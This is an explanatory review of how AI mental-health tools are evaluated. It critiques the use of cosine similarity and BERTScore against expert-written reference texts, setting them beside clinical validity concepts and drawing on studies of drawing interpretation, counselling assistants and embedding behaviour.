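# Evaluating AI mental-health tools: similarity to expert judgement and clinical validity

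## Tools, expert references and the terms of validation

AI mental-health tools are programs that take in what a person says, writes or draws and produce something a clinician might otherwise have produced, such as a symptom rating, a written interpretation, a summary of a therapy session or a reply to a patient. Most of the recent ones run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to generate more of it. Developers have to show that a tool's output is good, and they commonly do this by measuring how similar it is to a clinician's.

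In the House-Tree-Person test, which John Buck introduced in 1948, someone draws a house, a tree and a person, and a psychologist infers emotions and personality traits from the picture. The test is projective, which means it rests on the idea that whatever people do with an ambiguous task will reveal something important about their personality (Petersen's textbook chapter *Projective Personality Testing*). In *From Visual Perception to Deep Empathy*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 307 drawings that experts had already interpreted. They gave each drawing to Qwen-VL-Plus, a model that accepts images and text, with a standard prompt asking for a psychological interpretation. A second model then converted each interpretation into a list of 2,048 numbers, and the researchers calculated how similar the expert's list was to the model's. This similarity was their main measure of agreement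 between model and expert, and calculating it involved no separate information about the person who drew the picture.

### Tools that assess, treat and summarise

*Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI mental-health tools into three groups by clinical purpose. Assessment tools infer a person's psychological state, for instance by screening social media posts for depression or estimating suicide risk. Intervention tools, such as chatbots that coach people through cognitive behavioural therapy, treat or support people. Information synthesis tools condense material for professionals, for instance by summarising sessions.

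The drawing system is an assessment tool, as are the models in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (2026), which rated transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews on the 100 items of the AMDP system, a standard catalogue of psychiatric symptoms. *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing* (2026) deals with treatment. It compares a model's replies with those of therapists practising a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change. *psytechlab at CLPsych 2026* (Buyanov, Valieva and Mazurina, 2026) covers summarising. It presents a system entered in a research competition, where part of the task was to describe how a person's mental state shifted over a series of posts.

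These purposes call for different evidence. A treatment tool has to make people better, or at least leave them no worse, and a trial is the natural way to test that. A summary has to be accurate and include everything that matters, and it should save its reader time or improve a decision. An assessment is a claim about a person. Assessment is the main concern here because that claim can be wrong even if it is well written, and it may decide whether the person gets treatment.

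Some outputs fit more than one category, though. Gupta, Adhikary and colleagues (2026), in *InsightFlow*, used a model to turn transcripts of first therapy sessions into case formulations, diagrams of a patient's problems with arrows from causes to effects. Such a diagram condenses a conversation, so it could be classed as a summary, but an arrow from "job loss" to "insomnia" is also a judgement about why this patient cannot sleep, and it needs the same support as any other assessment.

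### Reference texts, embeddings and cosine similarity

A reference text is the expert-written interpretation, note or answer with which evaluators compare a tool's output. The term "expert" is used broadly. For the drawings, senior analysts from several interpretive schools wrote the references. The organisers of an earlier round of the posts competition relied on two master's students in clinical psychology, who were trained by a clinical expert and supervised by a more senior student (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task*). In the motivational interviewing study, the reference was what the therapist had said at that point in the session. Any reference text is only one of many that a competent person could have written about the same patient, since another clinician might have begun with the family history or left it out.

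To compare two texts by computer, researchers usually convert them into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents a text. The model learns from large amounts of language to give similar lists to texts with related content, so that a note about insomnia should end up closer to one about fatigue than to a recipe. Each list can then serve as a vector, an arrow pointing in some direction from a common origin. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows:

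cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results. The bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

In a simplified example with two-dimensional embeddings, the first number measures how much a text dwells on sleep and the second how much it dwells on mood. (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have a clear meaning.) A clinician's note has the embedding u = (3, 4) and the tool's has v = (4, 3). The dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Both embeddings have length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. If the tool's embedding were (6, 8), twice the clinician's, the cosine would be exactly 1, because it depends only on direction.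 If the tool's text did not mention sleep and had the embedding (0, 5), the cosine would still be 20/25, or 0.8, which suggests that a value that looks high can mislead.

The formula is the same with 2,048 numbers, but the sum is longer. Studies differ in the unit they compare. Wen and colleagues embedded each interpretation whole, while Gupta and colleagues embedded the pieces of their diagrams, looked for the best match between the machine's pieces and the clinician's, and averaged the cosines.

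Two other measures are common in this literature. ROUGE scores the overlap in words or word sequences between the tool's text and the reference text. BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives each word or word fragment an embedding that depends on its context, pairs it with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the cosine similarities. All these measures compare two texts, so they use information about the patient only if the texts contain it.

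### What a depression screen would have to show

Psychologists had terms for judging tests long before language models existed. Suppose a clinic asks every new patient to write a few paragraphs about the past two weeks. A model turns the answer into a depression score from 0 to 100, and the doctor assesses the patient further if the score is 60 or more.

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is across raters, occasions or items. If a patient's mood has not changed, a second answer two weeks later should get about the same score. If the clinic asks several questions about depression, the answers should roughly agree. Human raters should agree with one another, and a language model should give the same text the same score each time, though it may not. But a consistent score does not necessarily measure depression. A program that only counted the words in an answer would return the same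 number every time, even though the number would have nothing to do with depression.

Validity concerns what a score means. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (American Educational Research Association et al., 2014) apply the term to a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, not to the test itself. A score of 60 might justify a longer interview but be a very poor basis for predicting who will attempt suicide, so evidence that supports the first use does not validate the second.

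Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the psychological attribute its makers claim it measures, here depression. Petersen's chapter *Validity* describes two problems with a measure's content: gaps, where it misses part of the attribute, and intrusions, where it picks up something else. Depression includes sadness, loss of interest, disturbed sleep, low energy, changes in appetite and suicidal thoughts. If the screen ignores sleep, it has a gap. If it gives higher scores to people who write clumsily, that is an intrusion, because the score partly reflects something other than depression. Establishing construct validity takes many kinds of evidence, and no single number expresses it.

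Part of that evidence is convergent validity, which is agreement with other measures of the same attribute. The screen's scores should rise and fall with those on the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire. Another part is discriminant validity, which is a lack of agreement with measures of different attributes. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so some overlap is acceptable, but a screen that tracked anxiety as closely as depression would be measuring general distress. Petersen gives the example of counting backwards by seven. People with schizophrenia, anxiety or depression all tend to do badly at this task, so a poor performance does not indicate depression in particular.

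Criterion validity is how well a score relates to an external fact, such as a diagnosis, a hospital admission or the later course of an illness. The fact may be current, such as a clinician's diagnosis in the same week, or it may come a year later. Either way, it has to be established independently of the score. If the clinician sees the score before making the diagnosis, the two will agree partly because the score influenced the diagnosis.

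A screen could pass all of this and still be redundant. Incremental validity is what a score adds to the information already available. The clinic may already have the patient's history and a completed PHQ-9, which takes a few minutes and costs almost nothing. The model's score then has incremental validity only if it helps the doctor judge or predict better than with the history and PHQ-9 alone.

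Counting the screen's errors requires a reference standard, the best available independent method of establishing whether a person has the condition. For depression this is usually a structured diagnostic interview, in which a trained clinician asks set questions and applies set criteria. A reference text, such as an expert's paragraph about a patient, can serve as a reference standard only if it is based on a sound examination of the patient. The standard itself is also open to doubt. Petersen remarks that a diagnosis in clinical psychology is often not much more valid than the measure being tested.

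Two figures describe accuracy against that standard. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Say 200 patients take both the screen and the interview, and the interview finds depression in 40 of them. If the screen flags 32 of those 40, its sensitivity is 80%. If it clears 136 of the other 160, its specificity is 85%. A lower cut-off would catch more of the depressed patients but also flag more patients who aren't depressed. The chance that a flagged patient is depressed depends on both figures and on how common depression is in the clinic.

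Finally, a tool has clinical utility if using it improves decisions or patients' outcomes compared with not using it. This depends on the clinic as well as the tool, including what the doctor does with a score, what help is available, and what staff would otherwise have done with the time spent using it.

### From resemblance to benefit

Between a high similarity score and a tool that deserves a place in that clinic lie five separate claims:

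1. The tool's text resembles the expert's text.
2. The content of the tool's text agrees with the content of the expert's.
3. The expert is right about the patient.
4. The score holds for new patients.
5. Using the tool helps.

Each can be true while the next is false.

A tool's output can closely resemble an expert's and still disagree with it on a critical point. Suppose a clinician writes that a patient sleeps badly, has withdrawn from friends and has thought about suicide, and the tool produces the same note except that the patient "has not thought about suicide". The notes are nearly identical, but the difference could lead to the patient's death. Omissions can also be dangerous: Arnaout and colleagues point out that a summary may align with an expert's and still lack safety-critical information. Buyanov and colleagues give a similar warning about their own system, noting that a model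 can score well on automatic measures while leaving out important evidence or adding plausible statements that the posts don't support. Conversely, a tool that outputs only "82" does not resemble a clinician's prose but might identify depressed patients very well, so resemblance alone neither validates nor refutes a tool.

A tool and a clinician can write texts that agree completely in content and still both be wrong. For example, both might read that a patient is exhausted, has gained weight and takes no pleasure in anything, and conclude that the patient is depressed, when the patient actually has an underactive thyroid. That condition can produce the same complaints, and a blood test would have shown it. Only information from outside the two texts, such as that test, can reveal the error, however often the tool and the clinician agree on similar patients.

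Suppose instead that the expert was right about every patient in the study and the tool matched the expert each time. The patients were students who wrote long, fluent answers in their first language, but the clinic that buys the tool serves older people. Many of them write only two lines, and some describe distress as physical symptoms. Petersen mentions *hwa-byung*, a syndrome among Korean women in which emotional distress causes the feeling of an uncomfortable mass in the abdomen. A model that learned to detect depression from words for sadness could miss such a patient, and the original study's results would not have shown this problem.

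Even a screen that stays accurate in the new clinic may not help patients there. The doctors may have already recognised most of the patients it flags, or the wait for therapy may be nine months, so that an earlier flag only means a longer wait. False alarms also take up appointments that other patients needed, and a few people are wrongly labelled with a disorder. Finding out whether the benefits outweigh these harms requires comparing patients whose doctors use the screen with patients whose doctors do not.

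## The case for scoring tools by closeness to expert text

Psychiatrists diagnose depression by listening to the patient and comparing what they hear with written criteria. No blood test or brain scan can confirm the diagnosis, so a second psychiatrist who doubts it can only repeat the assessment. If the profession settles diagnoses by trained judgement, then a tool that writes what a trained clinician would have written is doing about as well as anyone knows how to check. Supervisors already assess trainees this way, by reading their case notes and asking whether an experienced colleague would have written much the same.

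Expert time is also scarce, and comparing outputs with existing expert text uses very little of it. *PsyDraw* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a House-Tree-Person screening tool for children in China whose parents left home to find work. It reports that there are some 67 million of these children and about 50,000 clinical psychologists in the country. With so few psychologists, convening a panel for every new version of a tool is impractical. Once an expert has written an interpretation, a computer can compare any number of outputs with it at almost no cost, and another team using the same texts and embedding model should get the same score.

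An evaluation can involve thousands of replies. Astrin, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested a system that suggests replies to volunteers on an Israeli suicide-prevention chat line. They took about 6,100 moments in real conversations and compared replies from four models, over 24,000 in total, with what the counsellor wrote. A clinician who spent one minute on each would need about 400 hours. The conversations were also so sensitive that the researchers could only use models running on local computers, and automatic scoring avoids showing the conversations to more people.

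Embeddings also handle paraphrase better than older automatic measures. If a tool writes "insomnia" where the expert wrote "cannot sleep", a measure that counts shared words finds no match, while a good embedding model places the two close together. Some embedding models work in several languages, so a researcher could compare a tool's English report with a Chinese psychologist's original without translating either.

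These scores are most defensible when used to rank versions of a tool. A developer with twenty candidate prompts can score them all overnight and send the two or three highest-scoring ones to clinicians. This use requires only that better versions usually score higher, not that any particular value, such as 0.75, means "good". Someone could accept it while rejecting every claim about clinical skill that rests on a similarity score.

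### The House-Tree-Person study

Wen and colleagues, who make the more ambitious claim, used 307 drawings with interpretations by six experts or expert sources. Some belonged to a structural school, which ties particular features of a drawing to particular meanings, and others to an imagistic school, which relies more on cultural imagery and clinical intuition. For each drawing, the researchers used Doubao-embedding-vision to embed the expert's text and Qwen-VL-Plus's, then calculated a single cosine similarity between them.

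The mean was about 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.058, and over 82% of the drawings scored above 0.70. The results differed a good deal by expert:

| Expert | Drawings | Mean cosine | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Long | 178 | 0.774 | 0.637 | 0.857 |
| Min Baoquan | 52 | 0.731 | 0.557 | 0.818 |
| Song Xingchuan | 6 | 0.726 | 0.692 | 0.760 |
| Yan Hu | 35 | 0.698 | 0.618 | 0.787 |
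| Zhang Tongyan | 32 | 0.674 | 0.568 | 0.841 |
| Li Hongwei | 4 | 0.604 | 0.558 | 0.678 |

Wen and colleagues conclude from these numbers that the model has "expert-level baseline comprehension" of the drawings, that it aligns with experts closely enough for practical use, and that AI could serve as an anchor for scoring the test.

Some of the figures are inconsistent. The overall mean is 0.748 in one passage and 0.7441 in another. The lower figure is probably right, since weighting the six experts' means by their numbers of drawings gives 0.744, but the difference hardly matters. A bigger problem is that the researchers write in the abstract that similarity "rose to 0.85" in the structural experts' data, and draw their conclusion about expert-level comprehension in the same sentence. Wang Long, the structural expert they single out, has a much lower mean, 0.7735 in their table and 0.787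 in their text. The 0.85 figure is close to the highest score for any of his 178 drawings, which was 0.8574.

Wang also supplied 58% of the drawings. If each expert counted equally, the overall mean would fall to 0.70, so the reported mean depends partly on whose interpretations were easiest to collect. Wen and colleagues suggest that Wang scored highest because his explicit reasoning is easier for the model to learn. That is possible, but the model only received a prompt and could not learn from Wang during the study. Wang's prose may instead be more like a language model's, or his drawings may have been plainer. The paper also cites published books by Wang and Hu, and Qwen-VL-Plus may have been trained on some of that material.

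Readers cannot tell whether 0.75 is high without a mismatched-pair baseline, which is the average similarity between the model's text about one drawing and an expert's text about another. Wen and colleagues do not report one. All the interpretations discuss a house, a tree and a person in the vocabulary of one profession, so even texts about different drawings will have a lot in common. If mismatched pairs averaged 0.70, nearly all of the 0.75 would come from the shared subject. If they averaged 0.35, the result would be good evidence that the model had responded to the individual drawing. Calculating the baseline needs no new data, because the 307 pairs of embeddings already yield 93,942 mismatched combinations.

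*Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, a 2026 study of drug side effects, compared a model's reasons with an expert's on a standard questionnaire about whether a drug had caused a reaction. It also compared explanations that belonged to unrelated questions, which had cos similarities of roughly 0.30 to 0.40. This gives readers a baseline for judging the scores of matched pairs. The same range can't be applied to the drawings, because embedding models differ in the values they typically produce.

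To judge whether the model is "expert-level", we also need to know how similar two experts' interpretations of the same drawing are, and that figure is missing. If pairs of experts averaged 0.68, the model, at 0.75, would be closer to an expert than experts are to each other, which would be a striking result. If they averaged 0.90, the model would be well short of expert level by the study's own measure. Everything Wen and colleagues published is compatible with either average.

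The study of the 307 drawings also reports no diagnosis, questionnaire score or later outcome for the people who made them. Whether such drawings reveal personality or illness at all is a separate dispute. A study can combine the two kinds of evidence. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025), a study of personality disorders that appeared the same month, used cosine similarity to compare the reasons that clinicians and models gave for their diagnoses. It also marked the diagnoses right or wrong against an established answer for each of seven cases. That is a small sample, but it lets readers check whether the assessor with the more expert-sounding reasons was also right about the patient.

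In the second stage of their work, Wen and colleagues built a system in which several models with different roles work on one drawing. An "Observer" records more than 150 visual details, an "Interpreter" assigns psychological meanings to them, a "Zeitgeist Observer" adds social context, and a "Listener" turns everything into a warm, encouraging report. The researchers tried the system on over 30 drawings and judged it by describing selected cases. They write that it corrected hallucinations, where a model reports details that are not in the picture, but they give no count of these errors with and without the system.

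Selected examples are weak evidence, as one case shows. A 25-year-old doctoral student drew a person with round hands and no fingers. The system took this as a sign that she could not "grasp" things and inferred that she knew what to do but struggled to start. It then cited surveys reporting that most doctoral students have trouble getting started. If the surveys are right, the inference would fit most doctoral students, whatever they drew.

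### Whether similar answers are more often right

Unlike the drawings, medical exam questions have an independent answer key. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) asked twelve language models 2,576 such questions without showing them the answer options. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each free-text answer matched the key, and the researchers then calculated the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the key. Answers judged to match had a mean similarity of 0.695, compared with 0.284 for those judged not to match.

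That is a large gap. If someone picks one accepted and one rejected answer at random, the accepted one has the higher similarity about 87% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The judge's verdicts also seem sound, since a veterinarian with clinical training reviewed 50 of them and agreed with 49.

The setting was very favourable, however, because the answer keys averaged 3.4 words. When the key is a disease name, a correct answer will usually contain that name or something close to it, and the key has little other content to affect its embedding. Counting shared words, with more weight for rare ones, did nearly as well, at 84%.

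Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested longer texts by showing the models only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the hidden question, which averaged 82 words. Reconstructions that the judge accepted as testing the same thing had a mean similarity of 0.571, and those it rejected had 0.431. An accepted reconstruction scored higher than a rejected one in about 73% of random pairs. The task differs from answering a question, so length may not be the only reason for the drop. But an interpretation of a drawing is much more like an 82-word case description than a three-word key, so the smaller gap is the safer guide to how well similarity would work for psychological reports.

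Automatic similarity measures can also be checked against human judgements of similarity. In *SEFORA* (2026), a study of teachers' feedback on student essays, human annotators scored how alike two pieces of feedback were, and the researchers tested which automatic measures followed those scores. Measures of word overlap had correlations below 0.1, while BERTScore and two smaller embedding models stayed below 0.3. Cosine similarity with a larger OpenAI embedding model reached 0.67, but only after the researchers introduced every text with a sentence explaining that it was an instructor's feedback on a student's paragraph. That correlation is substantial, accounting for a little under half of the variation in the human scores, but the researchers judged it too weak for reliable evaluation. The measure also needs checking again on each new kind of text, because it depends so much on the introductory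 sentence.

Researchers who work on medical notes have done that kind of checking, since reviewers can count a note's errors. *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (2023) compared automatic measures with human assessments of factual correctness, invented statements and omitted facts. One group of measures consistently followed the human assessments best, although measures could behave very differently across types of note. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) built on that result. It used ROUGE, BERTScore and a trained similarity score called BLEURT to grade corrections to clinical notes that contained a planted error, because these measures correlate well with human judgement on clinical text.

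Researchers rightly showed that the measures track human judgement on clinical notes before others used them to compare systems. But the scores still need careful reading. Two doctors also did the *MEDEC* task. The first correctly said whether a note contained an error 80% of the time and the second 72%, yet the first doctor's corrections had an average similarity score of only 0.45 with the reference corrections, against 0.71 for the second. Ranking the two by similarity alone would have put the doctor who was better at spotting errors well behind. Spotting an error and wording its correction are different tasks, and the first doctor also tended to write longer corrections.

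Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, tested 18 automatic measures against the time clinicians spent correcting computer-written notes and the numbers of errors and omissions they found. A count of the character changes needed to turn one text into the other did as well as the newer BERTScore, or better. Together with the exam results, this suggests that similarity to a reference carries information about quality, but that much of this information is available from the wording alone.

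### Similarity scores in counselling tools

The best recent example of using closeness to expert text to rank tools is *coTherapist*, an assistant that answers therapists' questions about techniques and diagnoses. Adhikary, Rawat and Chakraborty (2026) started from a small language model and improved it in stages, for instance by training it on psychotherapy textbooks and letting it look up passages while answering. They compared answers from seven versions with reference answers to 100 questions from a test set curated by a licensed clinical psychologist. BERTScore rose from 0.856 for the original model to 0.897 for the next-to-last version and 0.901 for the final one.

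The researchers then asked five clinical psychologists and fifteen psychology students to rate the last two versions without knowing which was which. The raters preferred the final version, so BERTScore had ranked the two correctly, but it barely reflected the size of the difference. The BERTScores were only 0.004 apart, while the average accuracy ratings were 2.1 and 4.2 on a five-point scale. A developer relying on ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, would have chosen the version that the raters considered far worse, because it scored 0.44 and the final version scored 0.42. Adhikary and colleagues warn that automatic measures miss the "relational, empathic, and reasoning qualities" of psychotherapy. The human raters saw only two of the seven versions, so the study can't show whether BERTScore ranked the others correctly.

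In the suicide-prevention work, similarity to counsellors was closer to being the goal itself. Astrin and colleagues wanted suggestions in the style of the organisation that runs the chat line, so they trained an open model on 800 of its conversations in Hebrew and 800 in Arabic. The trained system beat three general-purpose models on every similarity measure. On the ROUGE score for single words, it scored 0.23 in Hebrew, against 0.11 to 0.15 for the others, and 0.33 in Arabic, where none of the others exceeded 0.08. It also chose the same kind of response as the counsellor, such as reflecting a feeling back or asking an open question, 53% of the time in Hebrew and 74% in Arabic.

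Some of this gain probably comes from house style. Counsellors with the same training are likely to reuse phrases, and a model can reproduce those without getting any better at judging what a person in crisis needs. A mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake either, since one good counsellor might reflect a feeling where another would ask a question. The expert standard is also weak because the researchers selected conversations that had gone well, but only the counsellor rated each conversation, and the person seeking help did not. Astrin and colleagues acknowledge that "text similarity does not substitute for clinical effectiveness" and call for human assessment of the suggestions.

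Sometimes the reference text comes from an AI system rather than an expert. *EFT-CoT* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with emotion-focused therapy, which helps people attend to painful feelings before trying to change how they think. The researchers used a framework of eight cooperating models to write replies to about 67,000 requests for help from a Chinese advice site. They trained a smaller model on most of these replies and tested it on the remaining 6,740. Training raised its BERTScore from 78.96 to 88.35 out of 100. This is solid evidence that the smaller model had learned to imitate the framework, but it can't show that the framework's replies were good, so Du and colleagues treat the automatic scores as supplementary and base their main conclusions on other ratings.

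An earlier study of questions about depression, *Performance Assessment of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (Seo, Kim and Yang, 2025), relied more heavily on similarity. It compared answers from four models, all now long out of date, with existing answers from two sources. For research questions, the reference answer came from the abstract of a medical paper. For questions from the public website Quora, it was the answer with the most user votes, so it was chosen by a crowd rather than by experts.

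The researchers measured each answer's similarity to the reference as the cosine between embeddings of the two texts, using two embedding methods that gave very different scores. GPT-3.5's answers to the research questions averaged 0.63 with one method and 0.92 with the other. A reader who saw only the second figure would think the model nearly perfect. The averages also left out invalid answers, so the mean for PMC-LLaMA, one of the medical models, covers only 171 of 638 questions.

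Seo and colleagues acknowledge that no human expert checked whether the answers were accurate. Instead, they had a language model play mental-health experts and rate the answers' medical significance. On the research questions, GPT-3.5's answers were closer to the reference than those of Meta's Llama 2, but the simulated experts placed 51% of GPT-3.5's answers in the lowest category, against 12% of Llama 2's. On the Quora questions, Llama 2's answers were closer to the reference, but the simulated experts rated 77% of GPT-3.5's answers as highly significant, against 1% of Llama 2's. The two automatic methods ranked the models in opposite order both times, and there is no way to tell which ranking was right without a clinician reading the answers.

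## What cosine similarity and BERTScore respond to

Seo and colleagues scored the same answers with two embedding methods and got very different similarity scores. A similarity score has no unit, and its value depends on the embedding model, the kind of text and the length of the text, as well as on whether the tool agrees with the expert.

### What all reports of one kind share

Some algebra gives an idea of how much the subject matter and vocabulary common to all psychological reports can add to a cosine. Call the embedding of the tool's report u and the embedding of the expert's report v, and split each into two parts:

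u = m + a

v = m + b

The vector m stands for what all such reports share, while a and b stand for what the tool and the expert write about this particular patient. Assume that m, a and b are all at right angles to one another, so that the dot product of any two of them is zero. The tool's specific content is then unrelated to the expert's. Multiplying out leaves only the shared part:

u·v = |m|² + m·b + a·m + a·b = |m|²

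The right angles also mean that the squared length of u is |m|² + |a|² and the squared length of v is |m|² + |b|². This gives

cos(u, v) = |m|² / √((|m|² + |a|²)(|m|² + |b|²))

If |m|² is 3 and |a|² and |b|² are both 1, the cosine is 3/√(4 × 4), or 0.75, even though the tool and the expert agree on nothing specific to the patient. Wen and colleagues reported about the same average for their drawings. The algebra doesn't show whether this happened in their study, but 0.75 alone doesn't rule it out.

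The specific parts usually agree to some extent. If r is the cosine between a and b, the formula becomes (3 + r)/4, so scores range from 0.75 for unrelated content to 1 for perfect agreement. With a smaller shared part, say |m|² = 1, the formula is (1 + r)/2, and a score of 0.75 means that r is 0.5. The same score can therefore reflect no specific agreement or a fair amount of it, depending on the size of the shared part.

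A report with no specific content has the embedding m, so its cosine with the expert's report is still high, at 3/(√3 × 2), or 0.87. A report that adds specific content about the patient scores higher than this only if r is above 0.46. A developer who chooses prompts by cosine similarity may therefore choose the one that produces the vaguest reports.

People are also easily satisfied with vague descriptions of themselves. In an experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later gave them all the same text, presented as their individual results. The text came largely from an astrology book and included statements such as that they tended to be critical of themselves. On average, the students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. A tool that wrote this kind of text could get both high similarity scores and grateful feedback from patients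 because the text was vague.

Length can have a similar effect. Suppose that a report's embedding is the average of its sentences' embeddings, and that each sentence's embedding has a shared part with squared length 1 and a specific part with squared length 3. The specific parts are unrelated to each other. Two one-sentence reports about different patients then have a cosine of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. In nine-sentence reports, the specific parts partly cancel when averaged, which reduces their squared length to 3/9, or 1/3. The cosine rises to 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75, although the specific parts of the two reports are still unrelated. Real embedding models are more complicated, but many do average over the words of a text.

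The embedding model itself can add to the shared part. In some models all the vectors point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine. This is called anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it in three early language models and found that in the last layer of GPT-2, two randomly chosen words had an almost perfect cosine similarity on average. As Ethayarajh points out, if random pairs average 0.99, two items with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than the average random pair. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average from the study's scores.

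Newer models still differ widely in the cosine similarity they give random pairs of texts. Parupudi (2026, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*) tested nineteen embedding models and found that random pairs averaged 0.016 with all-mpnet-base, 0.31 with BGE-large, 0.70 with E5-large and 0.996 with GPT-2. A score of 0.75 would be far above the random-pair average for all-mpnet-base, barely above it for E5-large and well below it for GPT-2. Three of these four models were trained specifically to compare texts, so choosing a purpose-built model doesn't put scores on a common scale.

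### Controls that give a score meaning

Random sentences are too weak a baseline for psychological reports, because any two reports about drawings will be more alike than a report and a sentence about football. The mismatched-pair baseline, which compares reports about different patients, is stricter. Suppose matched pairs average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and mismatched scores have the same spread. The table shows how the result would be interpreted for three invented mismatched averages.

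| Mismatched mean (invented) | Chance that a matched pair scores higher than a mismatched one | Implied similarity of the case-specific parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 66% | 0.11 |
| 0.65 | 92% | 0.29 |
| 0.45 | over 99.99% | 0.55 |

The figures in the middle column rest on the assumption that both sets of scores follow a bell curve. The difference between two random scores then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or 0.071, and a gap of 0.03 is 0.42 of that. The last column uses the algebra above. If the specific parts of mismatched reports are unrelated on average, the mismatched mean estimates the contribution of the shared part, and r is (matched − mismatched)/(1 − mismatched). This correction is rough, because real embeddings don't separate cleanly into shared and specific parts, but it is more informative than the raw 0.75.

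Researchers should form the mismatched pairs within one expert's reports. If one expert writes long, structured reports and another writes short, impressionistic ones, a tool with a structured style will match the first expert's reports better, whichever patient they describe. Researchers should also include some pairs of patients with similar problems, because telling a depressed patient's report from a manic patient's is much easier than telling apart the reports of two depressed patients.

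Several other controls are worth running:

- A generic report: someone writes one plausible interpretation without looking at any case, and the researchers compare it with every expert text. If it averages 0.76 and the tool averages 0.75, the tool's score is no evidence that it used the patients' material.
- A deliberately wrong report: a clinician takes the expert's text and reverses its main conclusion. If this version scores higher than the tool's report, the measure can't detect the error that matters most.
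- Expert-to-expert similarity: two experts write about the same patient independently, which shows what competent reports typically score. A tool that scores higher than this is not necessarily better than an expert. It may write average text, which tends to be closer to each expert's report than two individual reports are to each other.
- A second embedding model: the researchers repeat the calculation and check whether the same tool still comes out ahead.
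- Matched length: the researchers compare reports of about the same length, or ask every tool for the same number of words.

Only the expert-to-expert comparison requires much new writing by clinicians, so there is little excuse for leaving out the others.

### The dispute over cosine

All this assumes that the angle between two embeddings is meaningful. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) argue in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that sometimes it isn't. They studied linear models used to recommend products, which give every user and every item an embedding and predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of the two.

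Suppose a user has the embedding (2, 1) and two items have the embeddings (1, 2) and (2, −1). The predictions are the dot products, 4 and 3, and the cosine between the items is 0. If we multiply the first number in each item's embedding by 3 and divide the user's first number by 3, the items become (3, 2) and (6, −1) and the user becomes (2/3, 1). The predictions are still 4 and 3, but the cosine between the items is now 0.73. If we instead divide the items' first numbers by 3 and multiply the user's by 3, the cosine is −0.73. All three versions make the same predictions, so they fit the training data equally well.

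Steck and colleagues prove that this freedom exists for one common way of training linear models. In an extreme case, a permitted version makes every item completely dissimilar to every other item. Another common training method gives unique cosines, but whether they are the best measure of similarity remains an open question. The researchers expect deep models, including today's text embedding models, to have similar or worse problems, but they do not prove this.

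*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the fault lies with the training. If training forces every embedding to have length 1, a rescaling like the one above is ruled out because it would change the lengths. The proof needs a sufficiently varied set of items, but any large collection of texts should meet that condition. For vectors of length 1, the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) is exactly half the squared straight-line distance, so ranking texts by angle or by distance gives the same order. Bouhsine concedes that the original warning holds for models trained on plain dot products, and that scaling their vectors to length 1 after training does not fix the problem.

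The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Steck and colleagues had already named training with cosine similarity as one remedy. The reply is convincing for the many sentence embedding models that normalise during training, because their scores rank texts in an order that does not depend on arbitrary scaling.

Parupudi's test supports this for ranking. It compared how well cosine and eighteen other simple measures matched the order of human labels on seven sets of sentence pairs. For the ten models with well-spread embeddings, the best alternative improved the rank correlation by only 0.001 on average. For the nine with crowded embeddings, it improved the correlation by 0.055, and removing the ten most dominant directions from the embeddings eliminated 87% of that advantage. E5-large counted as well spread because no single dimension held much of its variation, even though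 its random pairs had an average cosine of 0.70. A model can evidently have a high baseline and still rank pairs well, since the order stays the same if the model adds roughly the same amount to every score.

However, a stable ranking may not reflect clinical meaning. The well-spread models did very well on a standard benchmark of sentence similarity, with an average rank correlation of 0.86, but the correlation was only 0.24 on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that researchers built by scrambling words. Paired sentences in PAWS can share nearly all their words and still differ in meaning, as many sentences in clinical notes do.

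Embedding similarity is also unreliable for numbers. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested whether 24 models gave higher similarities to closer quantities, using phrases such as "5 meters" and "8 meters". Both of the models they examined most closely placed "2.5 meters" nearer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because "2.5 meters" and "7.5 meters" are similar strings of characters. Across all the tests, the best model ordered about 75% of comparisons correctly and the average model 68%, against 50% by chance. Larger and newer models were not clearly better. Learning new weights for the embedding dimensions helped only slightly, so the cosine formula is probably not the main cause of the errors.

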